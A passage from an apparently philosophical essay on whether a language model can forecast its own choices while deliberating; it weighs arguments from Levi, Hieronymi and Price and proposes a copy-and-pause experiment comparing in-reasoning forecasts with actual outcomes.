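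However, a forecast can be accurate even when interference is possible. In the example with r(p) = 0.2 + 0.5p, the interference is substantial, but an accurate forecast still exists. In Hieronymi's adoption case, you could defy your friend's prediction, but you don't want to, and you may grow more confident in it as you deliberate. Interference makes a forecast unreliable only when the agent is disposed to react against it, or when the forecaster hasn't allowed for the reaction.

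The standard experiments also can't test the thesis because of interference. They put the forecast and the choice in separate conversations to keep each from affecting the other, so the model isn't making the choice when it forecasts it.

### Three conclusions people might draw

Someone who thinks the results do not conflict with the thesis can point out that nearly all the accurate predictions came from runs in which the model had no choice to make. The remaining results, from questionnaires in the same conversation, concern general behavior and may be due to priming. This description of the evidence so far is correct, and it would still be correct if the models had scored perfectly on the same tests.

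So far, human examples such as the adoption case are better evidence than anything researchers have found in language models against the strongest form of the thesis, that forecasting one's current choice is impossible. Some may conclude that the model results also count against it. We could easily make a model write a probability after every step of its reasoning, but the number wouldn't necessarily express a belief. A defender of the thesis could say that the model is producing a plausible figure that has no connection to its choice, or that it stops deliberating whenever it writes one.

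A third conclusion is that predicting a choice is not the same as making it. Price offers some support for this in *The practical arrow* by imagining angels who sit on the shoulders of people in Berlin and try to predict what they will do. The angels want nothing and do nothing. Their presence may unsettle people and so make the predictions false, but the angels still don't decide what anyone does. Price then imagines a mind that observes its own body in the same way. It would have plenty of information about itself, and its predictions might interfere with its behavior, but it would not be an agent. So accurate self-prediction isn't enough for agency, and a model that predicts its own behavior well may only be observing itself.

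The comparison fits the standard experiments, where one run predicts the choice and another makes it. It fits the network's internal workings less well, because the angel and the Berliner are different beings, while both runs use the same weights. Guo and colleagues also found that a trained model's predictions probably reuse much of the computation behind its answers. Even if the two runs share that computation, they are doing different things.

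Hieronymi's distinction between two questions is enough to explain this. She imagines neuroscientists who put a chip in your brain and tell you that it will make you decide to go for a walk. You believe them, so you predict that you will walk. But you still have to decide to walk, for reasons such as wanting some air. Forecasting and choosing are therefore different activities, though one person can do both. Testing whether a model can do both at once requires an experiment in which it forecasts and deliberates in the same run.

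### How to test forecasts made during reasoning

The experimenters would need dilemmas or puzzles on which reasoning often changes the model's mind. They could divide the reasoning into sentences, as *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* (2026) does, and pause after a quarter, a half and three quarters of them. At each pause, they would make copies of the unfinished conversation and use them in five ways:

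1. Let 100 copies finish reasoning undisturbed. The share that choose A is the actual chance of A from that point.
2. Make other copies answer at once, which reveals the current leaning.
3. Ask other copies how likely it is that their finished reasoning will favor A. This is the forecast.
4. Have other copies state a forecast and then continue reasoning, to see whether the forecast changes the outcome.
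5. Give the unfinished reasoning to other models, including one trained on the first model's past reasoning, and ask them for the same forecast.

Suppose that at one pause, 80% of the interrupted copies answer A, but only 30% of the undisturbed copies end up choosing it. A forecast of 80% would just report the model's current leaning, while a forecast of 35% would suggest that the model can foresee its change of mind. But a model that always forecast 50% would also come closer to 30% than a forecast of 80% would, so the experimenters would need to test many pauses. If the model can foresee its choices, then among pauses with the same leaning, its forecasts should rise and fall with the actual chance that it ends up choosing A.

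If the other models forecast equally well, the first model has no privileged access to its future choice. Such access matters for most questions about self-knowledge, but not for whether self-prediction conflicts with Liu and Price's thesis that deliberation replaces finding out from evidence what one will do. Their thesis rules out a model forecasting its choice by reading its own unfinished reasoning, as an outsider would, and then continuing to deliberate.

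Defenders of the thesis could reply that the model stopped deliberating to answer the question and resumed afterwards. Experimenters could test this by asking the model for a new probability after every sentence and comparing these runs with uninterrupted ones. If the forecasts were accurate, and the model reasoned as carefully and reached the same conclusions in the same proportions, it would be hard to argue that forecasting had replaced deliberation. If the reasoning became shorter, or settled on whatever the early forecasts favored, prediction would be crowding out deliberation, the reverse of Levi's slogan.

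Levi could accept that a model's running forecasts are accurate and still call them useless. The experimenters could also test whether the forecasts are useful, with problems like Death in Damascus, where the best choice depends on what someone has predicted the agent will do. They would check whether the model chooses better when it keeps a running forecast than when it doesn't.
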